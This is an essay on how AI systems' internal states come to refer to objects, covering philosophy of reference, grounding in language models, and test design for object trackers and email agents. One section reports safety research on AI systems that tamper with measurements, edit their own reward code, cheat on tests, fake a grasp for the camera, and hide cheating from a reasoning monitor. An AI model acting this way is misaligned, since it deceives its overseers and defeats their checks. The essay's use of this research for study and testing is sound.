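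Another proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why nobody accepts this simple version. If someone mistakes a crumpled piece of paper for a cat, the paper has caused the thought "cat", so on this theory "cat" means "cat or crumpled paper" and the person has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. In the same way, if a white bowl set off a tracker's cup state, the state would mean "cup or bowl". The slipped pointer raised the same problem for one particular cup. A theory of reference has to make it possible for a tracker to be wrong.

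The philosopher Fred Dretske tried a stricter relation, which he called indication. A state indicates a fact only if the fact is certain given the state, under suitable background conditions. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor in a neighbourhood where only visitors ring doorbells. If squirrels began to ring them too, the ringing would no longer indicate a visitor. Dretske saw that indication can't be the same as representation, since a state can't falsely indicate anything. He proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating, even when it fails to indicate it.

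### Functions and the distal-content problem

Teleosemantics is a family of theories that derive meaning from function. On the usual account, the function of hearts is to pump blood because hearts still exist as a result of past hearts pumping blood. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has that function. Similarly, if evolution or learning has kept a state because it carried information about cups, its function is to carry that information, and it is in error when a bowl triggers it.

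Functions explain how a state can be wrong, but they don't by themselves determine whether it is about the cup or the cup's image. Dretske's example was a kind of ocean bacterium with internal magnets. The magnets pull it towards magnetic north, which takes it down into sediment with little oxygen, where it can live. Someone who holds a bar magnet nearby can lead it up into oxygen-rich water, where it dies. The magnets have misrepresented that water if their function is to indicate low oxygen, but they have worked perfectly if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection can't settle which function they have, because the magnets helped the bacteria find low oxygen *by* indicating the field. The same problem arises for a tracker, which finds cups by finding cup-like pixels. This is called the distal-content problem, which is how a state can be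 about a distant cause and not about something nearer in the causal chain.

In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson compares three solutions. Karen Neander's relies on the direction in which information is carried. A worm-shaped image on a toad's retina carries information about the worm, she says, but the worm doesn't carry information about the image. When two candidates are linked in this way, the content is the more distant one. Peter Schulte objects that this rule can select something too distant. If insects turned red when they ate potassium, and toads evolved to snap at red insects because toads need potassium, Neander's rule would make the toad's visual state about potassium, although she wants such states to be about the surface properties of objects.

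Schulte's own solution appeals to constancy mechanisms, which keep a perceptual state the same while the input changes. A tennis ball seems to stay the same size as it approaches, although its image on the retina grows. A good tracker similarly recognises the same cup near or far, in bright or dim light. Many pixel patterns produce the tracker's state, so the state can't be about any single one of them. It could still be about a long disjunction of patterns ("this one or that one or that one"). To exclude this possibility, Schulte adds a rule that prefers the least disjunctive candidate for what the state is about. Garson agrees with the result but considers the rule ad hoc.

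Garson prefers Dretske's answer, which depends on learning. A kangaroo rat may detect a rattlesnake by sight or sound and later learn its smell. Since the rat can keep learning new signs, its state can't be about a fixed list of stimuli, and the snake is the only candidate that stays the same. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, so the list is eventually fixed. Garson replies that the mechanism's function was to respond to whatever signs the animal happened to learn, not to a particular list.

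Loewer's objection is stronger for neural networks. Developers usually stop changing a network's weights before they release it, and a camera can produce only finitely many different images, so the list of images that activate a tracker's cup state is enormous but fixed during use. Garson's reply would help only if training had produced a mechanism for learning new signs of the cup. A tracker that works from pixels alone may have no such mechanism. A robot that recognises a cup by sight or touch, and can learn during use that this cup also rattles, more plausibly has a state that is about the cup.

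### The vector grounding problem

Language models raise the question in an extreme form because their training text is many steps removed from the things it describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether a model's lists of numbers can be about the world, or whether only human readers give them meaning. They separate five relations that people call grounding:

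| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and a thing in the world | "Cup" stands for actual cups |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations | "Cup" is linked to the look of a cup and the movement of grasping one |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Cup" is linked to "saucer" and "drink" |
| Communicative | The understanding of two speakers | A user and a robot settle which cup "that cup" means |
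| Epistemic | An expression and stored knowledge | "Cup" leads to an entry in a database |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem. Harnad's sensorimotor remedy connects words to sense-like representations but doesn't explain what makes those representations about anything. To show this gap, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that learns to predict the next moment from complete recordings of what people see, hear and do. Its words would have the richest possible links to sights and movements, yet it would have learned only from recordings of other people's contact with the world.

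*The Vector Grounding Problem* (published version, 2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. A system's internal states must stand in suitable causal-informational relations to the world, and a history of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

Text can satisfy the first condition indirectly. People write about the world they live in, so their writing carries information about it. Most people who talk about enriched uranium have never been near any, but their words still refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite experiments in which language models encoded the coordinates of cities, and in which GPT-3, given a few examples, produced roughly the right colour codes for colour names it had not seen paired with codes.

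The selection condition is harder to meet, since predicting the next word is a task about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is that when developers further train models on human preferences, with factual accuracy among the criteria, they strengthen states that help the model give true answers. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so a state that leads to a false answer has failed to do what it is for. The model can represent the world even if most of its answers are false, just as a prey animal can represent predators even if it often flees when none are there.

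They argue more tentatively that word prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it encoded the board position. When they changed a disc in its activations from "yours" to "mine", its predictions changed to fit the altered position. This shows that the network uses the encoding, but it can't show that training selected for the board over the text. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the position, so a state that summarises the moves correctly is also right about the board.

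The account has several critics. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could do just as well without referential grounding, in which case their success would not be evidence of grounding. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that any theory of grounding is just another description in words, so it can't connect anything to the world. This objection seems too demanding, since a theory of grounding has to state when a connection exists, not create one. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because a state that follows the facts and a state that follows what people usually write will give the same answers wherever the writing is accurate.

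Coelho Mollo and Millière set this difficulty aside. They think it is misguided to worry about exactly which content a state has once theories of content serve as scientific explanations. That is defensible if the aim is to show that a model's states are about something outside language. But someone who has to trust a robot needs to know whether its state tracks the cup or the image.

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's later blog post, *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, and asks how this differs. The two conditions may well imply that such a controller has a state about, say, temperature. This is less absurd than it sounds, because Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a state needs understanding to have content. Brain cells can represent edges without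 understanding what an edge is.

### What training selects for

The two conditions give different results for different kinds of training. A tracker trained to match boxes drawn by people has no access to the cup except through the images and the boxes. Suppose 200 of 10,000 boxes are wrong. If the annotators slipped at random, nothing in the images predicts the errors, and on new frames a state that follows the cup will agree with the boxes as often as any state can, about 98% of the time. If the annotators instead boxed the cup's reflection in a cabinet door whenever it appeared, a state that follows their habit agrees with the boxes 100% of the time and one that follows the cup still only 98%, so training favours the state that follows their habit. More generally, training favours a state that follows the object only as long as the network can't learn how the labels depart from the object.

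A tracker is more likely to learn a state about a cup itself if its training labels keep the same number on the cup while it is hidden. The image contains no pixels of the cup during those frames, so the network has to carry information over from earlier frames to give the right number when the cup reappears. Training therefore rewards states that persist while the cup is hidden, although someone could still argue that such a state is about a history of pixels.

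A VLM trained to match pictures with captions, such as CLIP, learns to fit what people write. If captions usually call a bowl of plastic fruit "fruit", a state that treats it as fruit does better in training than one that distinguishes plastic fruit from real fruit. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that CLIP is a poor candidate for referential grounding, since its training includes no standard that depends on the world. This seems too strict, because they grant that word prediction can select for the causes behind a text. People who write captions have usually seen the scene, or at least the picture, so caption matching might also select for the causes behind a picture. The two kinds of training may differ only in degree. VLMs that developers train further for correct answers about images are clearer candidates for referential grounding.

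An agent trained on task success has an advantage over both of these because its actions can fail in the world. For example, a robot that reaches for a printed picture of a cup grasps nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training a robot's model on the outcomes of its movements gives the model's states new functions tied to physical success. Attaching a language model to a robot without such training does not give its states these functions. In SayCan, a Google system from 2022, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Nobody trained that model on whether the robot succeeded, so its states gained no new function from the robot's body.

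If a person judges a robot's success by watching a video, training selects for whatever makes the video look right. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a robot to grasp an object by having people compare clips of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that helped people judge depth. Training an email agent carries the same risk if the reward depends on the message "sent successfully" rather than on whether Alex received anything.

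### Words that inherit their reference

Some philosophers think a system's words can refer without any selection history of this kind. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two identical strings of letters. Ants crawling in sand happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke texts the same sentence to a friend after reading it in an otherwise empty article. The ants' pattern has no meaning, but Luke's message makes a false claim about Peano. It is about Peano even though Luke's only substantial belief about him fits Gödel, who proved the result.

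Mandelkern and Linzen draw on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam to explain this. Luke has joined a community whose use of "Peano" leads back through a chain of speakers to Peano. In Putnam's example, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. Its people call it "water" and have the same beliefs about it as people on Earth had about water before modern chemistry. Their word still refers to a different liquid from ours, because its history leads back to the liquid on their planet. Speakers can also defer to experts, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false when they point at an elm and call it a beech.

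If reference works in this way, a language model that has never encountered Peano is in much the same position as Luke, because its input is text with a history. The remaining question is whether the model belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen think its ordinary-seeming use of language is evidence that it does, but they don't claim to have settled the question. One objection is that a speaker must be able to draw the usual inferences, for instance from "elm" to "tree". They answer that connections between words are what language models learn best. Another objection is that a speaker must intend to refer. If this means intending to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, Luke's case refutes it, because he refers to Peano even though his beliefs fit Gödel.

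*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) asks how far inherited reference can go. On the view it calls bibliotechnism, a language model is a cultural technology like a library, and its words refer only because people's words did. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to him even if the photocopier made it by accident. New sentences can work the same way. A program that replaces the name in "Shakespeare was born in 1564" with "Barack Obama" produces a false but meaningful sentence, because it takes the name from one source and the grammatical structure from another.

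Bibliotechnism is harder to defend when a model coins a name for something new. No earlier text used that name for that thing, so the name has no reference to inherit. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the simplest explanation may be that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions. Their argument relies on interpretationism, the theory that a system has such states if and only if they explain its behaviour well. Readers who reject interpretationism will find the evidence much weaker.

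Robots suggest another way to explain reference. Coradeschi and Loutfi's patrol robot named a garbage can Gar-36, a name no one had used for it before. We don't need desires to explain the robot's behaviour. The name belonged to that can because the can had caused the camera data in the anchor, and the program kept the name and the data together. Lederman and Mahowald's definitions exclude this case, since they reserve underived reference for things with beliefs, desires and intentions. The reference is hard to credit to the robot's engineers, because they had never seen that particular can.

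### Meaning from relations

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a term's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, or its relations to other concepts, rather than from reference. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be larger than a house or exist only online, and it would still be a stamp because of its relation to paying, letters and delivery. Many meaningful terms, such as "perpetual motion machine", refer to nothing. Piantadosi and Hill therefore treat reference as one optional part of a term's role, and they conclude that language models already have a good part of what gives human concepts their meaning.

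AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is evidence that a network can learn about things missing from its input. Its training data contained no zinc ions, yet it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where a zinc ion would be. The zinc had shaped the protein structures it learned from.

Relations among internal states can't determine which individual a state is about. Two robots of the same model could be in identical rooms, each facing a cup. Their internal states would be related in the same ways, so the conceptual roles would be the same. Yet when a user says "bring me that cup", each robot has to bring the cup in its own room. This applies Putnam's argument about water to cups. Piantadosi and Hill can accept it, since they don't deny that some concepts depend on reference, but they then have to add another theory to their own to explain what "that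 cup" refers to.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, by the physicist Joo Yull Rhee, tries to combine relations with reference. Rhee argues that reference depends on a *referential profile* rather than a single link between a word and a thing. A profile is a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that together pick out one thing. We can't inspect other people's thoughts, so we judge that they refer to Paris by whether they can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, answer questions and accept corrections. A language model has no memories or perceptions of Paris, but training can turn the traces of human profiles in text into numerical relations across its weights. Rhee regards this as a derivative kind of reference.

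Luke's case is a problem for a theory that relies on profiles alone, because nearly everything in his profile of Peano leads to Gödel. Rhee avoids this problem by accepting that a chain of use keeps a word connected to its referent. Rhee then uses the profile to explain how that connection affects what a speaker or model does.

### A new cup with no name

None of the theories based on language covers a camera's first view of a cup that nobody has named or written about. Kripke's chains start with a baptism, in which someone says something like "let's call this such-and-such". The baptism works only if "this" already refers to the object, so the theory assumes the link that needs explaining. Deference doesn't help, because there are no experts on this cup. Conceptual role doesn't distinguish the cup from an identical one, and the cup's profile is almost empty.

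Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, treats grounding as a matter of degree along three dimensions: functional, social and causal. Lyre judges that language models have decent functional grounding, weak social grounding and indirect causal grounding. The camera's causal contact with the unnamed cup is far more direct, but there is no social practice around the cup yet, and the system has had little chance to do anything with it.

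Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions can cover this case if the history of selection belongs to the mechanism that responds to the cup, since the cup itself has none. A newborn's heart has the function of pumping blood because of what earlier hearts did. Similarly, training on thousands of other objects can give a tracker's object records the function of following whatever object opened them. When the new cup opens a record, light from that cup provides the causal connection. That connection and the record's function together make the record about this cup and not about an identical one beside it. This is compatible with Pylyshyn's claim that an index needs no description. What the record is about still depends on what the training selected for, since a mechanism that learned to follow annotators' boxes would follow the new cup only where annotators would have boxed it.

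### When the reading and the fact come apart

The difference between object and signal becomes a safety problem when a system's reward depends on a sensor reading, because the system may learn to produce the reading without the thing it measures. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a clear example. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond, and people choose among its plans by looking at what a network predicts the cameras will show. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, which would look like a success on video.

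The network may well represent that the diamond is gone, because predicting the video requires working out what happens in the vault. ARC asked how to train a second component, the reporter, to read this from the network's internal state. Developers would train it on cases where people know the answer, but two different reporters do equally well on those cases. A direct translator reports what the network represents about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. They disagree only when the video is misleading, which is when the answer matters most. If people have labelled some misleading videos wrongly, the human simulator scores higher than the direct translator, like the tracker that learned the annotators' habit.

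For each training method it considered, ARC described a situation in which the method might still produce the human simulator. Penalising complicated reporters, for example, seems promising if honest translation is simple, but it fails if the network represents the world so differently from people that imitating a person is simpler than translating. ARC found no method that worked in every case it could imagine.

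*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) tests part of this problem with four text datasets in which several measurements are meant to show whether some outcome occurred. In one dataset, the outcome is that a piece of code is correct, and the measurements are test results. Some examples are trusted, meaning that nobody has tampered with their measurements. In the rest, the measurements may all be positive either because the outcome occurred or because of tampering. A detection method can learn from the trusted examples and from a model that predicts the measurements well. It must then separate the real successes from the fake ones without labels for them.

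Using several measurements resembles Dretske's proposal that a state with many routes to an object is about the object. The benchmark shows the limit of that idea, because a network can learn to track whether all the sensors give a positive reading instead of tracking the outcome, and the two differ only in the tampered examples. Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left clear room for improvement.

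Later in 2023, Mallen, Belrose and colleagues had more success with a different design in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, which let them control when the output differed from the truth. They then trained probes on the models' activations in prompts without "Bob", tested them on prompts with "Bob", and scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful prompts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. For instance, if the score were 0.90 on truthful prompts and 0.10 on untruthful ones, recovering 89% of the gap would mean a score of about 0.81.

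These results show that a model can retain an internal state that follows the facts even when its output doesn't. They are less informative about a model whose whole training depended on a faulty reading. Mallen and colleagues started with models already trained on ordinary text and added the errors afterwards, so training had favored representing the truth before it favored misreporting it. A network trained from the beginning on the vault's video might never have needed a separate state for the diamond.

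Other researchers have studied what systems do when they can change the reading themselves. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on in increasingly serious ways. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 trials, although it had not been trained to do so. Models trained only to be helpful made no such edits.

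A monitor's verdict is also a reading, like a sensor's. OpenAI researchers led by Bowen Baker reported in 2025 that a model trained on programming tasks sometimes made the tests pass without writing the program, and its written reasoning often revealed this. A second model, used as a monitor, could detect much of this cheating from the reasoning. When the researchers also rewarded the first model for reasoning in which the monitor found nothing wrong, heavy training taught it to keep cheating without revealing this in its reasoning.

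## How can one test that a reference follows the intended object?

A system that correctly names the cup hiding a ball after a shuffle may have followed the cup, but it may also have guessed, remembered where the ball started or found the answer in a file name. To find out which, a tester needs cases in which these explanations lead to different answers.

### Setting up the test

The tester first records which object is intended, somewhere the system can't read it. In a computer-generated shell game, the program that moves the cups can keep this record. With real cups, the tester can write a number on the underside of each one. For an email agent, the tester can create a directory containing two people called Alex, control both of their mailboxes, and note which Alex the user means. The record should cover every step, not only the final positions.

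The record also has to be independent of the system. If the tester takes the correct positions from a tracking program and the system relies on a similar one, both may lose the same cup at the same moment, and the mistake will count as a right answer. Writing the record before the run is also safer, because someone who decides afterwards which Alex the user meant may lean towards the one the agent chose.

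The next step is to list the ways a system could answer correctly without following the object. It might match the cup's appearance or the ball's original location. It might always give the same answer, such as "middle", which is often correct if the ball often ends up there. Or the answer may have leaked, perhaps through a file name, the order of the answer options or a copy of the test in the training data.

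Wrong answers need checking too. When Yang and colleagues tested the model InternVL3.5 on 107 real shell games, 83 of its replies lacked the required answer format. The benchmark's scoring program gave it 9.3%, far below chance. When they counted the first option letter in each reply instead, it scored 43.0%.

### Three cups and five strategies

Before running the test, the tester can work out the score each strategy on the list should get. For example, a system might always answer with the ball's original location. If the ball starts on the left and the tester swaps a random pair of the three cups, swapping left and middle moves the ball to the middle, swapping left and right moves it to the right, and swapping the other two leaves it where it was. After one swap, the ball is therefore equally likely to be in any of the three places, and further random swaps don't change this, so the system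 should be right 1/3 of the time.

The table assumes that the ball starts in each place equally often, and that a system with nothing to go on guesses:

| Test | Matches appearance | Matches location | Always says "middle" | Reads a leaked label | Follows the cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical cups, no swaps | 1/3 | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | 100% |
| Identical cups, random swaps | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 100% | 100% |
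| Cups of different colours, no swaps | 100% | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | 100% |
| Cups of different colours, random swaps | 100% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 100% | 100% |
| Same, but the target and another cup exchange colours midway | 0% | 1/3 | 1/3 | 100% | 100% |
| Identical cups, random swaps, false label | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0% | 100% |

VET-Bench uses identical cups with random swaps. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 mirrored videos, which work like a false label because a memorised answer would often be wrong after the flip.

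The colour exchange is useful because a system might follow motion when the cups are identical but rely on colour when they differ, as real cups usually do. The exchange has to involve the target. If the tester picked the two cups at random, the exchange would include the target only two thirds of the time. A system that matches colours would be right the other third of the time, as often as one that guesses.

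The swaps must be random as well. A tester who wants exciting games might use only swaps that move the ball. The probability that the ball is back where it started after *n* such swaps is

1/3 + (2/3)·(−1/2)ⁿ,

which is 0 after one swap and 1/2 after two. A system that matches location would then look hopeless in one version of the test and fairly good in the other.

Researchers have used versions of both controls. In *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (2021), people and neural networks had to follow one dot among 14 identical ones, so they couldn't identify it by appearance. In *Tracking objects that change in appearance with phase synchrony* (Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues, 2024), viewers had to follow one of 11 moving objects while all of them gradually changed colour and shape. The target began in a red square, and viewers had to say whether it ended up in a blue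 one. Some object always ended up in the blue square, so viewers couldn't answer just by checking whether the square was occupied.

People were right 92% of the time when colours and shapes changed, but only 79% when both stayed fixed. The changes probably helped because objects that change in different ways often look different when they meet. So a changing appearance doesn't by itself make a test hard. The cup test can mislead a system because another cup takes on the target's old colour.

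A test should also go beyond the training examples. Muzellec and colleagues tested video networks in 2024, and most did about as well as people when the colours came from the range used in training. When the colours were unfamiliar but the task was otherwise the same, all the networks except the researchers' own design performed close to chance.

### The same test with records

An email agent can take the same kind of test with records in place of cups. Suppose the user and the agent have already established that "Alex" means Alex Chen of the launch team and not Alex Kumar of customer success. Chen's record has the identifier 17 and comes first in the search results. Before the user writes "now send Alex the schedule", the tester makes one change to the directory:

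| Change | Shortcut it exposes | Where the shortcut leads | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search returns its results in a new order | Taking the first result | To whoever is now first | Email Chen |
| Chen's record gets a new name | Searching for "Alex" again | To Kumar | Email Chen under the new name |
| The directory issues new identifiers, and 17 now belongs to Kumar | Reusing the old identifier | To Kumar | Look Chen up again |
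| Another Alex joins the launch team | Taking any record that fits "Alex, launch team" | To either of the two | Find a further difference, or ask |
| Chen's record disappears | Taking the closest match that remains | To Kumar | Send nothing and report the problem |

The agent should trust the identifier after the renaming but not after the reissue. In both cases, record 17 no longer has the name Alex Chen, so the agent needs a detail that hasn't changed, such as a phone number or a start date, to tell the cases apart. The tester therefore has to leave one such detail in place, much as Liu and Lee's spacing rule leaves enough information in a video to follow each cup. If everything changes at once, the agent should ask.

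The user should mean Kumar in half of the trials, because an agent that emailed Chen out of habit would otherwise pass most of these tests. An agent that always asks which person the user means would never email the wrong one, so the tester should also count unnecessary questions. Each test also needs a version without the change, since an agent that also fails that version may simply be bad at sending email.

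The tester should score a run by checking the mailboxes, because neither the agent's report nor the email tool's confirmation shows who received the schedule.

### How many trials are enough?

A lucky guesser can look like a weak tracker. If a system guesses in 50 games with three cups, the probability of at least *k* right answers is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(50, i)·(1/3)ⁱ·(2/3)⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to 50,

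where C(50, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* games are right. This gives 7.6% for 22 right answers and 4.2% for 23. By the usual 5% standard, a system therefore needs at least 23 right out of 50, or 46%, before a tester can reject guessing. VideoINSTA, one of the video agents that Yang and colleagues tested, scored 42% on the VET-Bench cups. That is 21 right answers, and about one guesser in eight would do at least as well.

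The limit of 23 is for a single system. If 20 systems guess independently, the chance that at least one reaches 23 is about 58%. Raising the limit to 27 lowers this to about 4%. The limit also depends on the number of cups. Liu and Lee point out that the shell games in the Perception Test have two to four cups, so a guesser would be right half the time in some clips and a quarter of the time in others.

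A real ability can also go unnoticed. A system that follows the ball in a share *q* of the games and guesses in the rest has an expected accuracy of

q + (1 − q)/3.

If *q* is a quarter, this comes to 50%. Such a system would still get fewer than 23 answers right in about 24% of tests, so a score below that limit doesn't show that a system can't track at all.

Beating chance is a low bar. Three right answers in three games would already do it, since a guesser manages this only 3.7% of the time, but they would tell us very little about how often the system fails. GPT-6.1 got all 50 of the VET-Bench cup games right. A system with a true accuracy of *p* gets a perfect score with probability *p*⁵⁰, which is 61% for an accuracy of 99% and 7.7% for 95%. It drops to 5% at

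p = 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 94.2%.

A perfect score on 50 games is thus compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. (The common two-sided calculation gives a lower limit of 92.9% on accuracy.) GPT-6.1 also made no mistakes in 106 card games across VET-Bench and the new videos, which raises the one-sided limit for cards to 97.2%. Showing an accuracy of at least 99% would take 299 trials without an error.

An accuracy of 94% is enough for a party game, but an email agent that is right 95% of the time would misdirect one in every 20 messages. It would still have about a one in 13 chance of passing a 50-task test without a mistake.

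These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the cases of interest. Ten questions about one video are not independent, because a model that misses one event may get several answers wrong. And testing only short games, however many, doesn't reveal what happens in longer ones, as Claude Opus 5.5's results made clear.

### Asking about the steps

Running more trials can expose guessing, and so can asking for the ball's position after every swap. A guesser has a 1/3 chance of naming the final position after five swaps, but only a (1/3)⁵ chance, about 0.4%, of naming all five positions correctly. Asking after every swap would also catch a system that loses track of the ball partway through but still names its final position correctly.

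*Tracking the Truth* (Cao, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark, STEMO-Bench, which has 977 main questions about 88 videos and 2,516 supporting sub-questions. Trained annotators first wrote down what each object was doing at important moments and traced its identity from one moment to the next. A language model turned these facts into questions, and people checked them against the videos.

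One main question is whether player 66, in the red shirt, passes the ball to player 27 before a goal. Its sub-questions are whether player 66 wears a red shirt, whether 66 passes to 27, and whether 27 scores. The rule is that a right answer to the main question counts as understanding only if the answers to the sub-questions are also right.

The example also shows that good sub-questions are hard to write. All three facts would be true even if the goal came before the pass, so a model could answer every sub-question correctly and still have the order wrong. A model that always answered "yes" would also get every sub-question right. Adding a sub-question whose correct answer is "no", such as "Does player 27 pass to player 66?", would detect this.

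The benchmark's main consistency score is less strict than the rule. For each main question a model answered correctly, the score takes the share of sub-questions the model also got right, then averages those shares. Gemini-3.1-Pro answered 61.4% of the main questions correctly and had a consistency score of 69.2%. If every main question had three sub-questions, that score could mean that the model got all three right for 69% of its correct main answers, or for only about 8%. A tester who wants to apply the rule as stated should count the correct main answers for which the model also got every sub-question right.

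Consistency also doesn't measure how often a model is right. GPT-5's consistency score of 70.5% was slightly higher than Gemini-3.1-Pro's, but GPT-5 answered only 32.5% of the main questions correctly. Cao and colleagues break down consistency by type of question for three systems, and all three were least consistent on questions about identity. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 59.5% on those, compared with 71.2% on questions about sequences of actions.

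To check that the questions need the video, Cao and colleagues gave models only its middle frame. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy on the main questions fell from 68.4% to 28.5%, which they describe as close to chance.

### What internal evidence adds

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for the reference itself, for example by decoding. If a probe can predict from the activations which cup hides the ball, even in new games, the activations contain that information.

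But a probe can take the same shortcuts as a model. If most of its training games have few swaps, it may learn to read where the ball started, which will usually be the right answer, so the probe needs to go through the same table of tests. Quigley and Maynard (2025), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, also warn that a readout supplied by the tester is part of the measuring instrument, and its accuracy doesn't show that the model has any readout of its own.

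A causal intervention, such as the key swaps in vision-language models, tests whether the model uses the information. If the tester replaces the state for cup 2 with the state for cup 3, the answer should change to cup 3. This specific change is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy, but few kinds of damage would make it name one particular wrong cup.

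Interventions can understate or overstate a mechanism's importance. Quigley and Maynard note that switching off a mechanism may have no effect because another one takes over its function. A broad intervention may make the mechanism look too important by disrupting unrelated functions.

Neither kind of evidence shows that the link will hold in new conditions. For example, Ye and colleagues trained a small model on positions, and probes found a position code in short games that was missing in longer ones. The probes did help explain why the model failed in the longer games.

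### An audit in place of a verdict

Quigley and Maynard propose reporting the kinds of evidence side by side, because each addresses a different question, without a single verdict on whether a system's symbols are grounded. The auditor first declares the setting, the kind of meaning being assessed, the disturbances the system should withstand and the population of cases.

Their worked example is a small network that learned by trial and error to move around a 10-by-10 plane. It receives commands such as BLUE EAST, in which the colour names one of two landmarks and the direction names a step of length 1. The correct destination is one step from the landmark in that direction, and an attempt succeeds if it ends within 0.5 of that point. Training left out two of the eight commands, BLUE EAST and RED WEST.

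| Criterion | What it asks | Result for the network |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Do the links belong to the system, and did it acquire them itself? | Yes, through its own training |
| Preservation | Do single words keep their intended meaning? | Largest error 0.098 |
| Faithfulness, match | Do whole commands lead to the right place? | 7 of 8 succeed; largest error 0.580 |
| Faithfulness, cause | Does the mechanism produce the success, and did training keep it for that reason? | Success falls from 7 of 8 to 0 without it; the reason is unresolved |
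| Robustness | How far can a small disturbance move the result? | 0.840 at worst, 0.095 on average |
| Compositionality | Do known words combine correctly in new commands? | 1 of 2 new commands succeeds |

The command that failed was RED WEST. The profile shows that the network's own positions for RED and WEST, added together, would have landed inside the target area. Those positions were therefore accurate enough, and the error came from how the network combined the two words. A success rate of 7 in 8 could not show where the error came from.

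To measure the causal contribution, Quigley and Maynard subtract the success rate with the mechanism off from the rate with it on:

7/8 − 0 = 0.875.

This is well above the required 0.10. But switching the mechanism off made the network ignore the direction, and a landmark is always a full unit away from the right destination, so the network could hardly have succeeded without the mechanism. The intervention here confirms what the network's behaviour already suggested. It would be more informative in a shell game, where several mechanisms could produce the same answer.

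In the robustness result, 256 random disturbances shift the outcome by an average of 0.095, well within the target radius of 0.5. The worst disturbance of the same size shifts it by 0.840, enough to miss the target. Random shuffles can likewise fail to include the one sudden reversal that makes a tracker swap its labels, so testers should also search for the hardest shuffle.

The unresolved entry is about the network's training history. Under teleosemantic theories, what a mechanism refers to depends on why training kept it. Training may have kept this one because it brought the network closer to the target, rather than because it got the network inside the target area. Quigley and Maynard say that retraining with different rewards could help to settle this, but they didn't try it. The question is still open even for a toy network with eight commands, so a quick answer is unlikely for a commercial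 model whose training records are private.

Quigley and Maynard also suggest an experiment to test whether a state is about the object or the signal. It would compare a system trained on images and captions with one trained by acting in the world, both equally accurate at matching words to images. The tester would give both the same physical task, break the usual link between caption-like cues and success, and measure how much each system's mechanism still contributes. They predict that the mechanism of the system trained by acting will contribute more and lose less. Nobody has yet reported a result.

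### Candidates that never come apart

All of these tests separate things that usually go together. In 1960, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that some candidate referents can't be separated at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the argument through his story of a translator who meets a speaker of an unknown language. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "gavagai". The translator points at other rabbits and at an owl, and the speaker agrees or disagrees as expected, so "gavagai" seems to mean "rabbit".

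But "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well as "rabbit", because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts. "Rabbit at a moment" fits too. Quine argues that the translator can't settle the question by pointing at the rabbit's ear, then at its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the translator also has to translate "is the same as". If the speaker's phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", the answer will be yes even if "gavagai" means a rabbit part.

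Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to defend the idea of asking the speaker, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard sided with Quine, arguing that a sufficiently strange translation will always fit the speaker's new answers too.

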